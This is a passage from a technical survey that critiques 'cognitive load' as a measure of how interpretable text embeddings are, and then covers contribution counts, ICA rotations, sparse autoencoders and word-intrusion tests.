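Tang and colleagues avoid the threshold in one version of QIME, their medical embedding. They encode the text and all 8,855 questions with the same black-box encoder, then set the dimensions for the 256 questions closest to the text to 1. The cognitive load of any pair of texts therefore cannot exceed 256. They tried limits from 8 to 1,024, and quality usually peaked at 128 or 256, then levelled off or fell, which they attributed to redundancy among the selected questions. A refined version picks the questions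 one at a time and penalises any that resemble those already chosen.

With the ones limited in this way, a 1 now means that a question is close to the text's topic, even if the answer is no. For the patient with lung cancer and chest pain, one of the three highest-scoring questions in QIME is whether there is evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart, though the case description mentions no such infection. A reader who took the 1 for a yes would be misled, but this would not raise the cognitive load.

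### Replacing specific questions with general ones

Oda and colleagues extended cognitive load in 2026 in two ways. First, they defined it for tasks other than comparing two sentences. For retrieval, it is the number of questions that get a yes for both the query and the top-ranked passage. For clustering, it is the number of questions that get a yes for every text in a cluster:

load(V) = |{ i : vᵢ = 1 for every v in V }|

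where V is the set of embeddings in the cluster. This definition has an awkward side effect. A single no removes a question from the count, so adding texts to a cluster can only lower its load. If 999 texts out of 1,000 are about health and one is not, the question about health drops out, although it is the best description of the cluster.

Oda and colleagues' second extension reduces the load by summarising the shared questions. They divide the corpus that Sun and colleagues used into 40 clusters, split each into five, and repeat the split twice more. At each level, they generate contrastive questions for every cluster. They then link each question to a more general one from the parent cluster at the level above. To choose it, a language model turns the questions into statements, and a second model estimates the probability that the specific statement entails the general one, meaning that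 the general one must be true if the specific one is. The general question with the highest probability becomes the "parent question".

When two texts share yes answers, the reader sees the parent questions instead of the originals. If T(i) is the parent of question i and I is the set of shared questions, the new load is the number of distinct parents:

load after replacement = |{ T(i) : i in I }|

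Twenty specific questions about insects might all lead to one parent, which would then count once.

The table shows embedding quality at each level, with a threshold of 0.5 and scores averaged over the datasets for each task. The last row is Oda and colleagues' rebuilt version of CQG-MBQA, which keeps more questions than the original.

| Embedding | Clusters | Questions | STS (Spearman) | Clustering (V-measure) | Retrieval (nDCG@10) |
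|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 213 | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| Level 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 5,000 | 16,419 | 79.28 | 38.16 | 30.93 |

Oda and colleagues compared load and quality at several thresholds and focused on 0.3, where quality peaked. Level 4 had almost the same load and quality as the rebuilt CQG-MBQA, so the hierarchy alone did not make the embedding easier to read. Going from level 3 to level 4 raised the load sharply and improved quality only slightly, so they recommended level 3. The scores in the table support this choice for STS, where level 3 scores half a point lower, but for retrieval the loss is considerable, at more than four points out of 32.

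Replacing questions with their parents lowered the load on all three tasks. The load fell most at the deeper levels and at low thresholds, where texts share the most questions. Quality did not fall, and could not have, because the replacement changes only what the reader sees and the system still computes its cosines from the specific questions. Any drawback would come from parents that do a poor job of summarising the questions they replace.

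Oda and colleagues checked this with the same entailment model. For many pairs of levels, the model assigned a probability above 50% that the specific question entailed its general counterpart in more than 67% of cases. General questions rarely entailed the specific ones, as expected if the parents are more general. These results are encouraging, but the check is a little circular because the same model had chosen the parents. Every question also gets the best parent available, even if that parent is poor, so up to a third of the replacements between some levels may not follow from the original questions.

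Their worked example shows both the appeal and the risk of replacing specific questions with broader ones. The query is "what level is blood pressure too low", and the passage explains that many healthy people have readings of 90/60. Two of the shared questions are whether the article is likely to be used in academic settings and whether it intends to explain a concept. A parent question, whether the article is concerned with enhancing understanding or skills, replaces both. Two more, on clinical or educational context and on health conditions, become a question about physical or anatomical concepts. Replacing four questions with two halves the load, but neither new question mentions blood pressure, and a text can be about health without discussing anatomy.

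General questions have another advantage when only a few questions can be used. Oda and colleagues drew random samples of specific questions to match the number available at a higher level. At a threshold of 0.3, the two sets performed about equally well on STS. At 0.7, the general questions did better, especially in small sets, because most of the specific ones were answered no for nearly every text and so carried little information. Questions at all four levels are about equally long, so general questions reduce the reader's effort only if there are fewer of them.

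### Faults on binary vectors

Cognitive load has several weaknesses even on the binary embeddings that Sun and colleagues designed it for. Adapting the formula to real numbers would not remove these weaknesses.

Cognitive load ignores every question on which the texts differ. In the chocolate example, four of the nine questions separate the two titles, and a reader needs those four to understand why the cosine is 0.71 and not 1. One of them asks about neurological conditions. Sun and colleagues single it out as evidence that their embedding captures subtle differences, but it adds nothing to the load. The bag-of-words embeddings of the two Apple sentences have a load of 7, which leaves out "not", the word that reverses the meaning. In the blood pressure example, the answer to the question about accepted blood pressure thresholds is no for the query and yes for the passage. This difference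 is presumably the best reason to show the passage to that user, since the passage supplies what the query lacks, but it does not count toward the load either.

The formula could include these differences. If the two texts have a and b yes answers and share s of them, then a + b − s questions have at least one yes. For the chocolate titles, this is 7 + 7 − 5, or 9. A measure based on this count would give better scores to pairs with fewer yes answers overall, rather than to pairs that simply have little in common.

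The existing measure does favour them. For binary vectors, the cosine is s / √(ab), so the load can be written as

s = cos(u, v) × √(ab)

With a and b fixed, the load rises and falls with the similarity of the texts. In the version of QIME with exactly 256 ones per text, the load is 256 times the cosine. Two near-identical sentences would then have a load close to 256 and two unrelated sentences a load close to 0, although saying that two texts share nothing is hardly a better explanation than listing what they share. Averaging over the same sentence pairs for every embedding, as Sun and colleagues do, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an embedding can still get a lower average by giving all the pairs lower similarity.

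Cognitive load also treats every item as equally easy to read. A load of 6 might take a few seconds to read with bag-of-words, but with LDIR it could mean reading several paragraphs. Even a short question, such as "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?", may well leave a reader wondering what would count as a yes. Tang and colleagues argue that interpretability depends on the granularity and clarity of the questions or anchors as well as their number, but cognitive load measures only the number. It can also exaggerate the effort, because ten questions that ask nearly the same thing take less thought than ten unrelated ones.

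Finally, an embedding whose values are all 0 gets a perfect score, because its load is 0 for every pair of texts. Any question-based system that uses a threshold would produce this embedding if the threshold were set at 1. The embedding cannot rank texts, because its vectors have length 0 and their cosine is undefined. Sun and colleagues and Oda and colleagues guard against such cases by reporting load together with quality. Oda and colleagues look at the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on one measure without losing on the other. Reporting quality rules out the all-zero embedding as a practical choice, but load alone is still no evidence of interpretability.

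### What goes wrong with real values

On real-valued vectors there is a more basic problem, because the formula no longer counts anything. The four anchor dimensions that Wang and colleagues print for their two example titles, one about entity recognition and one about a patch antenna, are enough to show this. The inner product is

0.7554 × 0.3941 + 0.5312 × 0.3373 + 0.3801 × 0.6874 + 0.3607 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.97

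The four products are about 0.30, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.24. A reader who wants to understand the comparison has to consider four anchors, which all contribute a similar amount. But as a count of anchors, 0.97 would mean slightly less than one.

With binary vectors, the sum of the products determines the number of shared items, but with real-valued vectors it does not. A single product of 1 gives a total of 1, and so do a hundred products of 0.01. In the first case, one dimension explains the whole inner product. In the second, the reader would have to look at a hundred dimensions, each of which explains only 1% of it. The two cases get the same score, even though the first is much easier to understand.

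Negative values make the problem worse, because products can cancel. For the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), the products are 0.48 and −0.48, so the cognitive load is 0. That is a perfect score, but the reader must still weigh two strong contributions, one for similarity and one against. If the second vector were (0.5, −0.8), the load would be −0.08, which makes no sense as an amount of effort. Black-box embeddings usually contain many negative values. Anchor-based embeddings can contain them too, because a cosine can be negative, although all eight values in the example from Wang and colleagues are positive.

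The total also depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying u by a number c and v by a number d multiplies every product by cd:

⟨cu, dv⟩ = cd⟨u, v⟩

Halving both titles' values reduces the inner product from about 0.97 to about 0.24, but the cosine stays at about 0.85 because the product of the lengths in its denominator shrinks by the same factor. The ranking of texts by cosine and everything a reader could learn by comparing the anchors with one another also stay the same. Someone could therefore lower the load just by dividing every embedding by ten. Binary embeddings can't be rescaled this way because their values must be 0 or 1.

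Giving every vector length 1 would fix the scale, but it would also make the load equal to the cosine, so a low load would mean only that the texts are dissimilar. For the two titles, the load would be 0.85, the same score that the explanation was meant to account for. A text compared with itself would have a load of 1, the worst possible value. Two texts whose vectors are at right angles would have a load of 0, and two whose vectors point in opposite directions would have the best possible load, −1.

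Averaging over many pairs would not help. An encoder whose cosines all fall between 0.8 and 0.9 would look much less interpretable than one whose cosines range from 0 to 1, even if both ranked every pair in the same order and neither had interpretable dimensions.

Another remedy is to count the non-zero products. This gives the original load on binary vectors, but on dense vectors it gives the number of dimensions, because nearly every value is non-zero. The two titles get 4 on the four dimensions shown. On the full embedding, practically every pair would get 500 with LDIR-500 and 1,024 with AnglE, the encoder beneath it. A score that is the same for every pair cannot distinguish an easy explanation from a hard one. It also cannot distinguish anchors from dimensions with no stated meaning, so a black-box embedding with 400 dimensions would score better than LDIR-500. The count is also fragile,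 since adding a millionth to each value of sparse vectors would raise it from a handful to the maximum without noticeably changing any cosine.

### The raw scores for LDIR

Wang and colleagues consider the metric inapplicable to LDIR's real values but still computed it for them, obtaining averages of 47 with 500 anchors and 14 with 200 on the seven STS datasets. Their table lists these scores alongside loads that are actual counts, including those of binarised versions of LDIR, so readers can easily compare numbers that measure different things. For example, the 47 for LDIR-500 is close to the 43 they estimated for CQG-MBQA with 1,000 questions. The 43 means that two sentences share about 43 yes answers, whereas the 47 is a sum of 500 products and doesn't correspond to any set of 47 anchors.

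The raw scores reflect how large the products are. Dividing by the number of anchors gives an average product of 0.094 for LDIR-500 and 0.07 for LDIR-200. If the anchors in the two versions were equally close to the test sentences, 500 anchors would produce two and a half times the total of 200, but the actual ratio is nearly three and a half. Farthest point sampling may be the reason. It picks the most outlying texts early, so later anchors are likely to be closer to ordinary sentences and to add larger products. If so, part of the difference between 14 and 47 comes from where the anchors lie rather than how hard they are to understand.

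The choice of encoder would affect the load even more. With an encoder whose cosines all fell between 0.8 and 0.9, each product would be between 0.64 and 0.81, and the same 500 anchors would give a load between 320 and 405, even though the reader would have the same texts to read.

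## Counting the dimensions that matter in a dense embedding

Oda and colleagues describe cognitive load as the number of questions a person has to ask when interpreting an embedding, so a version for dense embeddings would need something to count. Researchers can convert the real values to zeros and ones and count the positions where both embeddings have a one, or keep the values and count the dimensions that supply most of the inner product. They can also rewrite the vector as a combination of a few learned features and count those. Each method produces a usable count, but it may describe a different embedding from the one a search engine would use.

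### Turning the values into zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues binarised LDIR by setting each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. They then applied the original formula, so the load is the number of anchors whose values are among the 25 highest for both texts.

| Embedding | Average load after binarisation | Range across datasets | STS after binarisation | STS with the real values |
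|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIR-500 | 14 | 12 to 15 | 75.87 | 82.82 |
| LDIR-200 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 71.34 | 81.99 |

Wang and colleagues give only one value of k and do not state whether it applies to both versions. The loads suggest that it does not. If k were 25 throughout, two test sentences would share 56% of their top anchors in LDIR-500 but only 20% in LDIR-200, even though overlap is more likely when 25 anchors are picked from 200 than from 500. If k were 10 for LDIR-200, so that both versions used 5% of their anchors, the share for LDIR-200 would be 50%. The drop in load from 14 to 5 would then mostly reflect the smaller k, and would not mean that 200 anchors are easier to read than 500.

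Binarised LDIR-500 has a load of 14 and scores 75.87 on STS, whereas the dense version scores 82.82. The binarised score is slightly below that of the full CQG-MBQA (77.60) and about level with that of the 1,000-question version, which has an estimated load of 43. Anchors still compare well with questions at that level of quality, but binarisation has removed the quality advantage that was the main argument for dense values.

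Converting the embedding to ones and zeros unavoidably loses some information. When every text has exactly 25 ones, the cosine between two texts is the number of ones they share divided by 25, so it can take only 26 values. An anchor at 0.9 also counts the same as one at 0.5 if both are in the top 25.

Wang and colleagues also report STS averages of 79 to 80 for LDIR-500 with binary distances such as Jaccard and Dice. Presumably they used these distances to compare each text with each anchor, which again produces a vector of real values, so the scores are probably not evidence of a better way to binarise LDIR-500. If the embeddings being compared were binary, the Jaccard score J and the Dice score D would satisfy J = D / (2 − D). Both would then rank the sentence pairs in the same order and get the same correlation, but the reported averages are 79.49 and 80.07.

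A bigger problem is that k caps the load, just as the limit of 256 questions did in QIME. Any dense embedding gets a load of 25 or less, even AnglE, whose 1,024 dimensions are unreadable. Choosing a smaller k can lower the load further.

Random values would do better still. Suppose an embedding gave every text 500 random numbers. Each of the 25 ones in the first vector would have a 25 in 500 chance of meeting a one in the second, so the expected load is

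25 × 25 / 500 = 1.25

That is a better score than LDIR's 14 and even bag-of-words' 6. Yet LDIR's load of 14 is a good sign, because it means the test sentences share about eleven times as many top anchors as they would by chance. This overlap makes the embedding's cognitive load score worse.

A fixed threshold would not force 25 ones on a text that resembles none of the anchors, but the result can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. For the two titles about entity recognition and a patch antenna, all eight printed values exceed 0.33, so with that threshold the load on the four anchors is 4. With a threshold of 0.40 the load is 0, and nothing about the titles or the anchors makes 0.33 the better choice.

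### Counting contributions

The alternative is to leave the values unchanged and look at the contributions, cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, which add up to the inner product. The table gives them for the two titles. Its last column, used later, shows the contributions after subtracting 0.5 from every embedding value.

| Anchor | Title A | Title B | Contribution | Share of the total | Contribution after subtracting 0.5 |
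|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named entities | 0.7554 | 0.3941 | 0.298 | 31% | −0.027 |
| 2. Learners' emotions | 0.5312 | 0.3373 | 0.179 | 18% | −0.005 |
| 3. Slot antenna | 0.3801 | 0.6874 | 0.261 | 27% | −0.022 |
| 4. Monopulse antenna | 0.3607 | 0.6561 | 0.237 | 24% | −0.022 |

One way to count is to add up the contributions, starting with the largest, until they reach 90% of the inner product. The three largest here reach only 82%, so the count is 4. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and negative contributions can make the count misleading. For example, contributions of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9 total 0.1, so the first alone passes 90% of the total and the count is 1. Using absolute values for both the contributions and the total would give a count of 3.

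The effective number needs no cut-off:

N = (Σ|cᵢ|)² / Σcᵢ²

If n dimensions contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, N equals n. If one dimension dominates, N is close to 1. Political scientists apply the same formula to seat shares to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament. For the two titles, N is 0.975² / 0.245, or about 3.9.

This fixes several problems with the raw inner product. On binary vectors with s shared ones, N = s² / s = s, which matches the original cognitive load. Rescaling either vector leaves N unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount. A single contribution of 1 gives a count of 1, and a hundred contributions of 0.01 each give a count of 100. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), whose inner product is 0, get a count of 2.

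Both counts are constructions, and no published evaluation of interpretable text embeddings seems to have tested whether they reflect the effort of reading an explanation. LDIR would also do poorly on them. When all m contributions are positive, the effective number N equals m / (1 + r²), where r is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Even if LDIR's 500 contributions varied so much that r was 1, N would be 250, which is more anchors than any reader would go through for one pair of texts.

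### Why the two counts disagree

If binarisation keeps the top two values of each title, title A gets ones for anchors 1 and 2, and title B gets ones for anchors 3 and 4. The overlap is 0, although the effective number is 3.9 out of a possible 4.

Binarisation identifies the anchors that stand out for each text separately. As a reader would expect, a paper on entity recognition and a paper on antennas share none of these anchors, but that doesn't explain why their cosine is 0.85. The contributions do, because they show that the cosine comes from anchors that are close to one title and unremarkable for the other. Even an irrelevant anchor has a value of 0.34 to 0.39 in this example, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives about 0.25. Much of the similarity therefore comes from a background level that the titles probably share with most other texts.

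Centring removes the background by subtracting each dimension's average over a collection of texts. If the average on all four anchors were 0.5, every contribution would be negative, as in the last column of the table, and the cosine would be −0.77 instead of 0.85. The effective number would still be about 3.4, but it would now count anchors on which the titles differ. A report of a contribution count should therefore give the signs of the contributions and state whether the values were centred.

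Centring also has drawbacks. The centred cosine is a different score, so it cannot explain the ranking of a system that uses the original one. It also depends on the collection. The average similarity to an antenna paper is presumably higher among engineering papers than among news articles, so the same two titles would get different explanations in the two collections.

### Low counts without meaning

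A low contribution count can also come from a dimension that nobody can interpret. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured each dimension's contribution to the cosine for half a million random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. An effective number calculated from those averages would be about 1, close to the best possible value.

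In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension had an average value of 180, while the average over the other dimensions was close to zero. It made almost any two tokens look similar, but it did not carry a clear shared meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, cosines from the remaining dimensions explained only about 3% of the variation in the original cosines. They found that such "rogue dimensions" correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and that they influence the models' predictions much less than the cosines.

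Standardising the vectors, by centring each dimension and dividing it by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. This is a good reason to check for dominant dimensions before counting contributions. However, the experiment used the internal vectors of language models, and text encoders trained to produce useful cosines may be less affected by dominant dimensions.

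A contribution count also differs from the number of dimensions a system needs. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that randomly removing up to half of an embedding's dimensions caused only minor losses in retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two encoders, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost little classification performance with 8 dimensions, or 0.2% of the originals. Retrieval and STS were more sensitive to the reduction.

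These results do not mean a reader could explain a score with a handful of dimensions. If the contributions are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a random 500 will supply about half of every inner product and about half of every squared length, so the cosines will hardly change. Random deletion can thus leave the scores nearly unchanged because no small set of dimensions accounts for them.

### Finding axes with fewer contributions

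Contributions depend on the choice of axes, so a suitable rotation might concentrate them in fewer dimensions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) does this with independent component analysis (ICA) and is the closest work to a tested contribution count. It mainly uses GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional vectors for 400,000 English words.

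They centre the vectors and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variance. They then whiten the result by rescaling each component to variance 1, which leaves the components uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates the whitened vectors to make the components as statistically independent as possible, and each vector is finally scaled to length 1. Because ICA adds only a rotation, the cosine between two vectors is the same on the whitened PCA axes as on the ICA axes, but the individual axes contribute different amounts to it.

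The cosine similarity between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485 on both the ICA and PCA axes. On the ICA axes, one component contributes 0.296, or 61% of the total. Its highest-scoring words include "infrared", "sunlight" and "glow", so the researchers label it "spectrum". On the PCA axes, the largest contribution is 0.024, and the top five together make up only 21% of the total.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use a significance test to decide how many axes to report. They derive the distribution a contribution would follow if the two vectors were unrelated, then keep the axes whose contributions are implausibly large under it, correcting for testing 300 axes at once. For "ultraviolet" and "light", the two axes that pass are "spectrum" and "chemistry". An axis of function words, such as "but" and "though", narrowly fails.

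The two axes that pass the significance test supply only 67% of the cosine. Reaching 90% would take at least 15 axes, because the fifth-largest contribution is only 0.007. A reader who wants the gist of a comparison might prefer the significance test, which picks out the contributions that stand out from chance. Someone who has to account for the score needs the longer list from the 90% rule, which includes enough contributions to reproduce most of the score.

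The distribution that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive also gives a baseline for the effective number. Under their assumptions, two unrelated vectors with d dimensions have an effective number of about 4d / π², or 0.41d, which is about 122 for 300 dimensions. The effective number would have to be well below this baseline to show that a set of axes concentrates the similarity in fewer dimensions. The baseline would not suit LDIR's values, which are uncentred and mostly positive.

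Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether a few contributions are enough to keep the score useful. They summed only the p largest contributions and used the result as the similarity score. Across 8 word-similarity tasks and 30 analogy tasks, ICA consistently did better than PCA, even for small p. This is good evidence that ICA concentrates the useful part of the cosine in fewer dimensions, although the test did not involve readers.

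The number of significant axes also depends on the model. For the same two words taken from a sentence, three axes pass the test with the language model Pythia-160m and at least five with GPT-2. All these cosines are computed from centred and whitened vectors, which Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge are not the original embeddings. An explanation of these cosines may therefore not hold for the cosines of the original embeddings.

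The method is less certain to work for whole texts. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) fitted ICA to 25 text encoders using pairs such as questions and answers, or sentences and their translations. They compared the two texts in each pair on every axis, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the differences were spread across the axes. The coefficient is 0 when the texts differ equally on all axes and close to 1 when nearly all the difference is on a single axis. The difference between English and French sentences was concentrated in a clear peak for one encoder but not for another.

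This measures concentration in real-valued text embeddings, but it applies to differences between texts and does not directly measure products. Myntti and colleagues saw the clearest peaks with 32 or 64 components. With more components, they found no peaks or the calculation failed to converge, which they attribute to their small and homogeneous datasets of 80 to 5,000 pairs. Reducing 1,024-dimensional embeddings to 32 components cannot in general preserve all their cosines. Applying the approach of Yamagiwa and colleagues to complete text embeddings might therefore require a much larger and more varied dataset.

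### Recoding with a sparse autoencoder

A rotation cannot produce more axes than the embedding already has. A sparse autoencoder drops this limit and represents each vector with a few features from a much larger set. Its encoder multiplies the dense vector h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets all but the strongest results to zero. The outcome is a long sparse code z. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

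ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j in the embedding space and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the search encoder SimLM's embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries from MS MARCO. They used 32 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, which would be 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. Training keeps an average of k features active per text, so some texts can have more active features than others. *Xetrieval* (2026) describes a design for search embeddings in which no text can have more than k active features.

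To measure what recoding loses, Park and colleagues replaced the original embeddings with the rebuilt ones and repeated the searches. The error in the table is a fraction of the error from always predicting the average embedding. MRR@10 is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. The last two columns show results for queries from a 2019 search competition.

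| Features active per text | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 | nDCG@10 | Rank correlation with the original results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | none | 0.411 | 0.714 | not applicable |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.928 |
| 48 | 0.16 | 0.338 | 0.624 | 0.936 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.347 | 0.640 | 0.949 |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.371 | 0.664 | 0.959 |

More active features reproduce the embedding more accurately but make the explanation longer. With 32 features, MRR@10 falls by a fifth, even though the rank correlation is 0.93 and the share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000 drops only from 98.6% to 96.4%. The rebuilt vectors seem to preserve a query's rough neighbourhood better than the order of its top results. The part of the vector that the features leave out may therefore explain why one passage came first and another third.

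### Features and the similarity score

Even a good reconstruction does not make the number of shared features an explanation of the score. If u = û + e and v = v̂ + f, where e and f are the reconstruction errors, the inner product is

u · v = û · v̂ + û · f + e · v̂ + e · f

The features account only for the term û · v̂. Leaving the constant vector b aside, that term is itself a sum over pairs of features:

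û · v̂ = Σⱼ Σₗ zⱼ(u) zₗ(v) (dⱼ · dₗ)

With 32 active features in each text, the sum can have 1,024 terms, because any feature of the first text can pair with any feature of the second. Only the terms with j = l involve a shared feature. If one text's only active feature has direction (1, 0) and the other's has direction (0.6, 0.8), the texts share no features, but their cosine similarity is 0.6.

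*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* offers a way to avoid the double sum when explaining a single sentence vector s. The contribution of feature k is its average activation over the sentence's tokens times the inner product of its direction with s:

aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

A version for two texts would multiply each activation in the first text by dₖ · v, where v is the whole vector of the second. If the first text had 32 active features, the explanation would have 32 terms, plus the constant and the error. But it would list only the first text's features, so swapping the texts would give a different list for the same score.

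Averaging the tokens' codes hides some information, because a feature that is moderately active throughout a sentence can get the same average as one that spikes on a single word. Averaging also makes the code less sparse, because a feature that is active in any token remains in the sentence's code.

Sparsity per token can be misleading because a whole text can have many more active features than any one of its tokens. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows 16 active features per token out of 32,768 and adds up the codes over the text. A passage of 100 tokens could have up to 1,600 active features, more than the number of dimensions in most dense embeddings.

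Clavié and colleagues discard the decoder after training and rank documents by treating the features as words in BM25, a long-established search formula that gives rare terms more weight. They do not try to reproduce the dense score. For both single-vector encoders they tested, this produced better search results than the encoder's own cosines, which suggests that the token vectors contain useful information that the usual score does not use. For the same reason, the shared features explain the new ranking but not the old one. Park and colleagues also built a search method directly on their features, but its best version reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, below the original embedding's 0.411.

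Counting shared features also has the same problems as binarisation. If each text has 32 active features, the count cannot exceed 32. Two random sets of 32 out of 24,576 would share only 0.04 features on average, so a meaningless code would again get the best score. Reporting the reconstruction error alongside the count would make such a code easy to detect, because random features would reconstruct the vectors badly.

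The size of the feature set also affects the count. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports "feature splitting" in text embeddings, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones. Articles on tennis and football might share one sport feature in a small set but have separate features in a larger set. The count of shared features would then fall even though the dense vectors had not changed.

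*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* presents vectors that a sparse autoencoder produces from the internal activations of a large language model, not from a text embedding. These vectors may be useful for exploring a collection of texts, but they do not describe what an encoder such as AnglE computes.

A sparse autoencoder trained on a black-box encoder's embeddings replaces dimensions that have no stated meaning with features that someone can at least try to describe. But one trained on LDIR's vectors would replace 500 anchors that anyone can look up with thousands of features that still need descriptions. The number of active features also would not measure how many anchors a reader has to consider.

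## Testing whether a dimension has one recognisable meaning

A short list of dimensions explains a comparison only if a reader can tell what each dimension is about. Intrusion tests check this by showing a judge several items that score high on one dimension and one that does not. The judge has to pick out the odd one, which is easy if the high-scoring items share a visible theme; otherwise the judge can only guess.

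### How an intrusion test works

The researcher ranks items, such as words or texts, by their value on a single dimension and takes the top four or five. The researcher then adds an intruder, which is an item from the lower half of the same ranking that is in the top 10% on some other dimension. The judge sees these items in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. The dimension's score is the share of attempts in which the judge finds the intruder, and the researcher has to compare it with the share expected from guessing.

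Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, give the example of "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son", with "bigram" as the intruder. Anyone who knows the words would pick "bigram", so a dimension with these top words passes. The paper also lists "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic" as the top words on a dimension of ordinary word vectors. "Bigram" would hardly stand out among these, so a judge would have to guess.

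With six items, a guess is right one time in six. On an embedding with 500 meaningless dimensions, a single judge would therefore find the intruder on about 83 of them. If three judges all had to find it independently, the number would drop to two or three. Average accuracies need a similar correction. If a judge recognises the theme on a share p of the dimensions and guesses on the rest, the accuracy with n items is

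accuracy = p + (1 − p) / n

An accuracy of 65% with five items thus corresponds to a recognisable theme on about 56% of the dimensions.

Requiring the intruder to score high on another dimension is meant to make it a plausible word with its own theme, but on dense vectors this rules out almost no words. If the dimensions were independent, a word's chance of reaching the top 10% on at least one of 299 other dimensions would be 1 − 0.9²⁹⁹, which is practically 1. With nine other dimensions, it would be 61%. To narrow the choice substantially on a dense embedding, a rule would have to take the intruder from the very top of another dimension.

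### From topics to word vectors

The test comes from research on topic models, which sort a collection's vocabulary into themes and rank the words within each one. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced it to find out whether people could make sense of those themes, and found that models that predicted unseen text better could have less meaningful themes. Embeddings may have the same problem.

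Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the test to word vectors in 2012 by treating each dimension as a topic. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues used it in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) to support their hypothesis that sparse vectors have more interpretable dimensions than dense ones. Three people looked at sets of five words, four from the top of a dimension and one intruder. The researchers started with the dimensions on which words varied most, so the results may not hold for the others.

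The choice of vocabulary also affects the difficulty of an intrusion test, because a judge who does not know a rare word cannot tell whether it belongs. In 2018, the developers of SPINE, a method for making sparse word vectors, ran an intrusion test with a vocabulary of only 15,000 words, according to *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024). In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) tested SPINE and another sparse method, SINr, on a large French corpus and kept most of the vocabulary. Both methods gave promising results, but the researchers concluded that the task is much harder under these conditions than earlier tests on frequent words had suggested.

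*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) also objects that every evaluation needs new human work, and that the test gives a yes or no for each dimension although interpretability comes in degrees. The second objection applies to a single attempt, but a researcher can repeat the test with different intruders and use the accuracy to measure how interpretable the dimension is. Someone guessing among five items has a 3% chance of finding five or more intruders in ten attempts. If 500 dimensions were all meaningless, about 16 would still reach that score by chance.

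The 2017 paper offers an alternative that needs no judges. It compares the words with the highest and lowest values on each dimension to 110 ready-made categories and gives the dimension the score of its best match. The embedding's score is the average over all dimensions. This method gives a graded score and takes little effort to repeat, but it can detect only the themes on the list.

### The distance ratio

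Park, Bak and Oh wanted to test 300 dimensions under many conditions, which was impractical with human judges. They replaced the judge with a formula, which they adapted from a 2016 study of sparse word embeddings. For each dimension a, it compares two average distances:

DR = (1/d) Σₐ D_inter(a) / D_intra(a)

Here d is the number of dimensions, D_intra(a) is the average distance between pairs of the top five words, and D_inter(a) is the average distance from the intruder to those five words. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. If the kinship words had an average cosine of 0.6 with one another and 0.1 with "bigram", the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

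They used the ratio to test whether rotating word vectors makes the dimensions easier to read. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on the English Wikipedia with two standard methods, skip-gram and GloVe, and then applied rotations that psychologists use to make sense of questionnaires. These rotations look for axes on which each word has only a few large values. If λᵢⱼ is the value of word i on dimension j, they minimise

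f = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼ² λₗⱼ²

The first sum grows when one word has large values on several dimensions, and the second grows when several words have large values on the same dimension. The setting κ, between 0 and 1, balances the two sums. The table shows results for three rotations that keep the axes at right angles.

| Word vectors | Distance ratio, skip-gram | Distance ratio, GloVe |
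|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse version with 3,000 dimensions | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Rotated with parsimax (κ near 0) | 1.596 | 1.261 |
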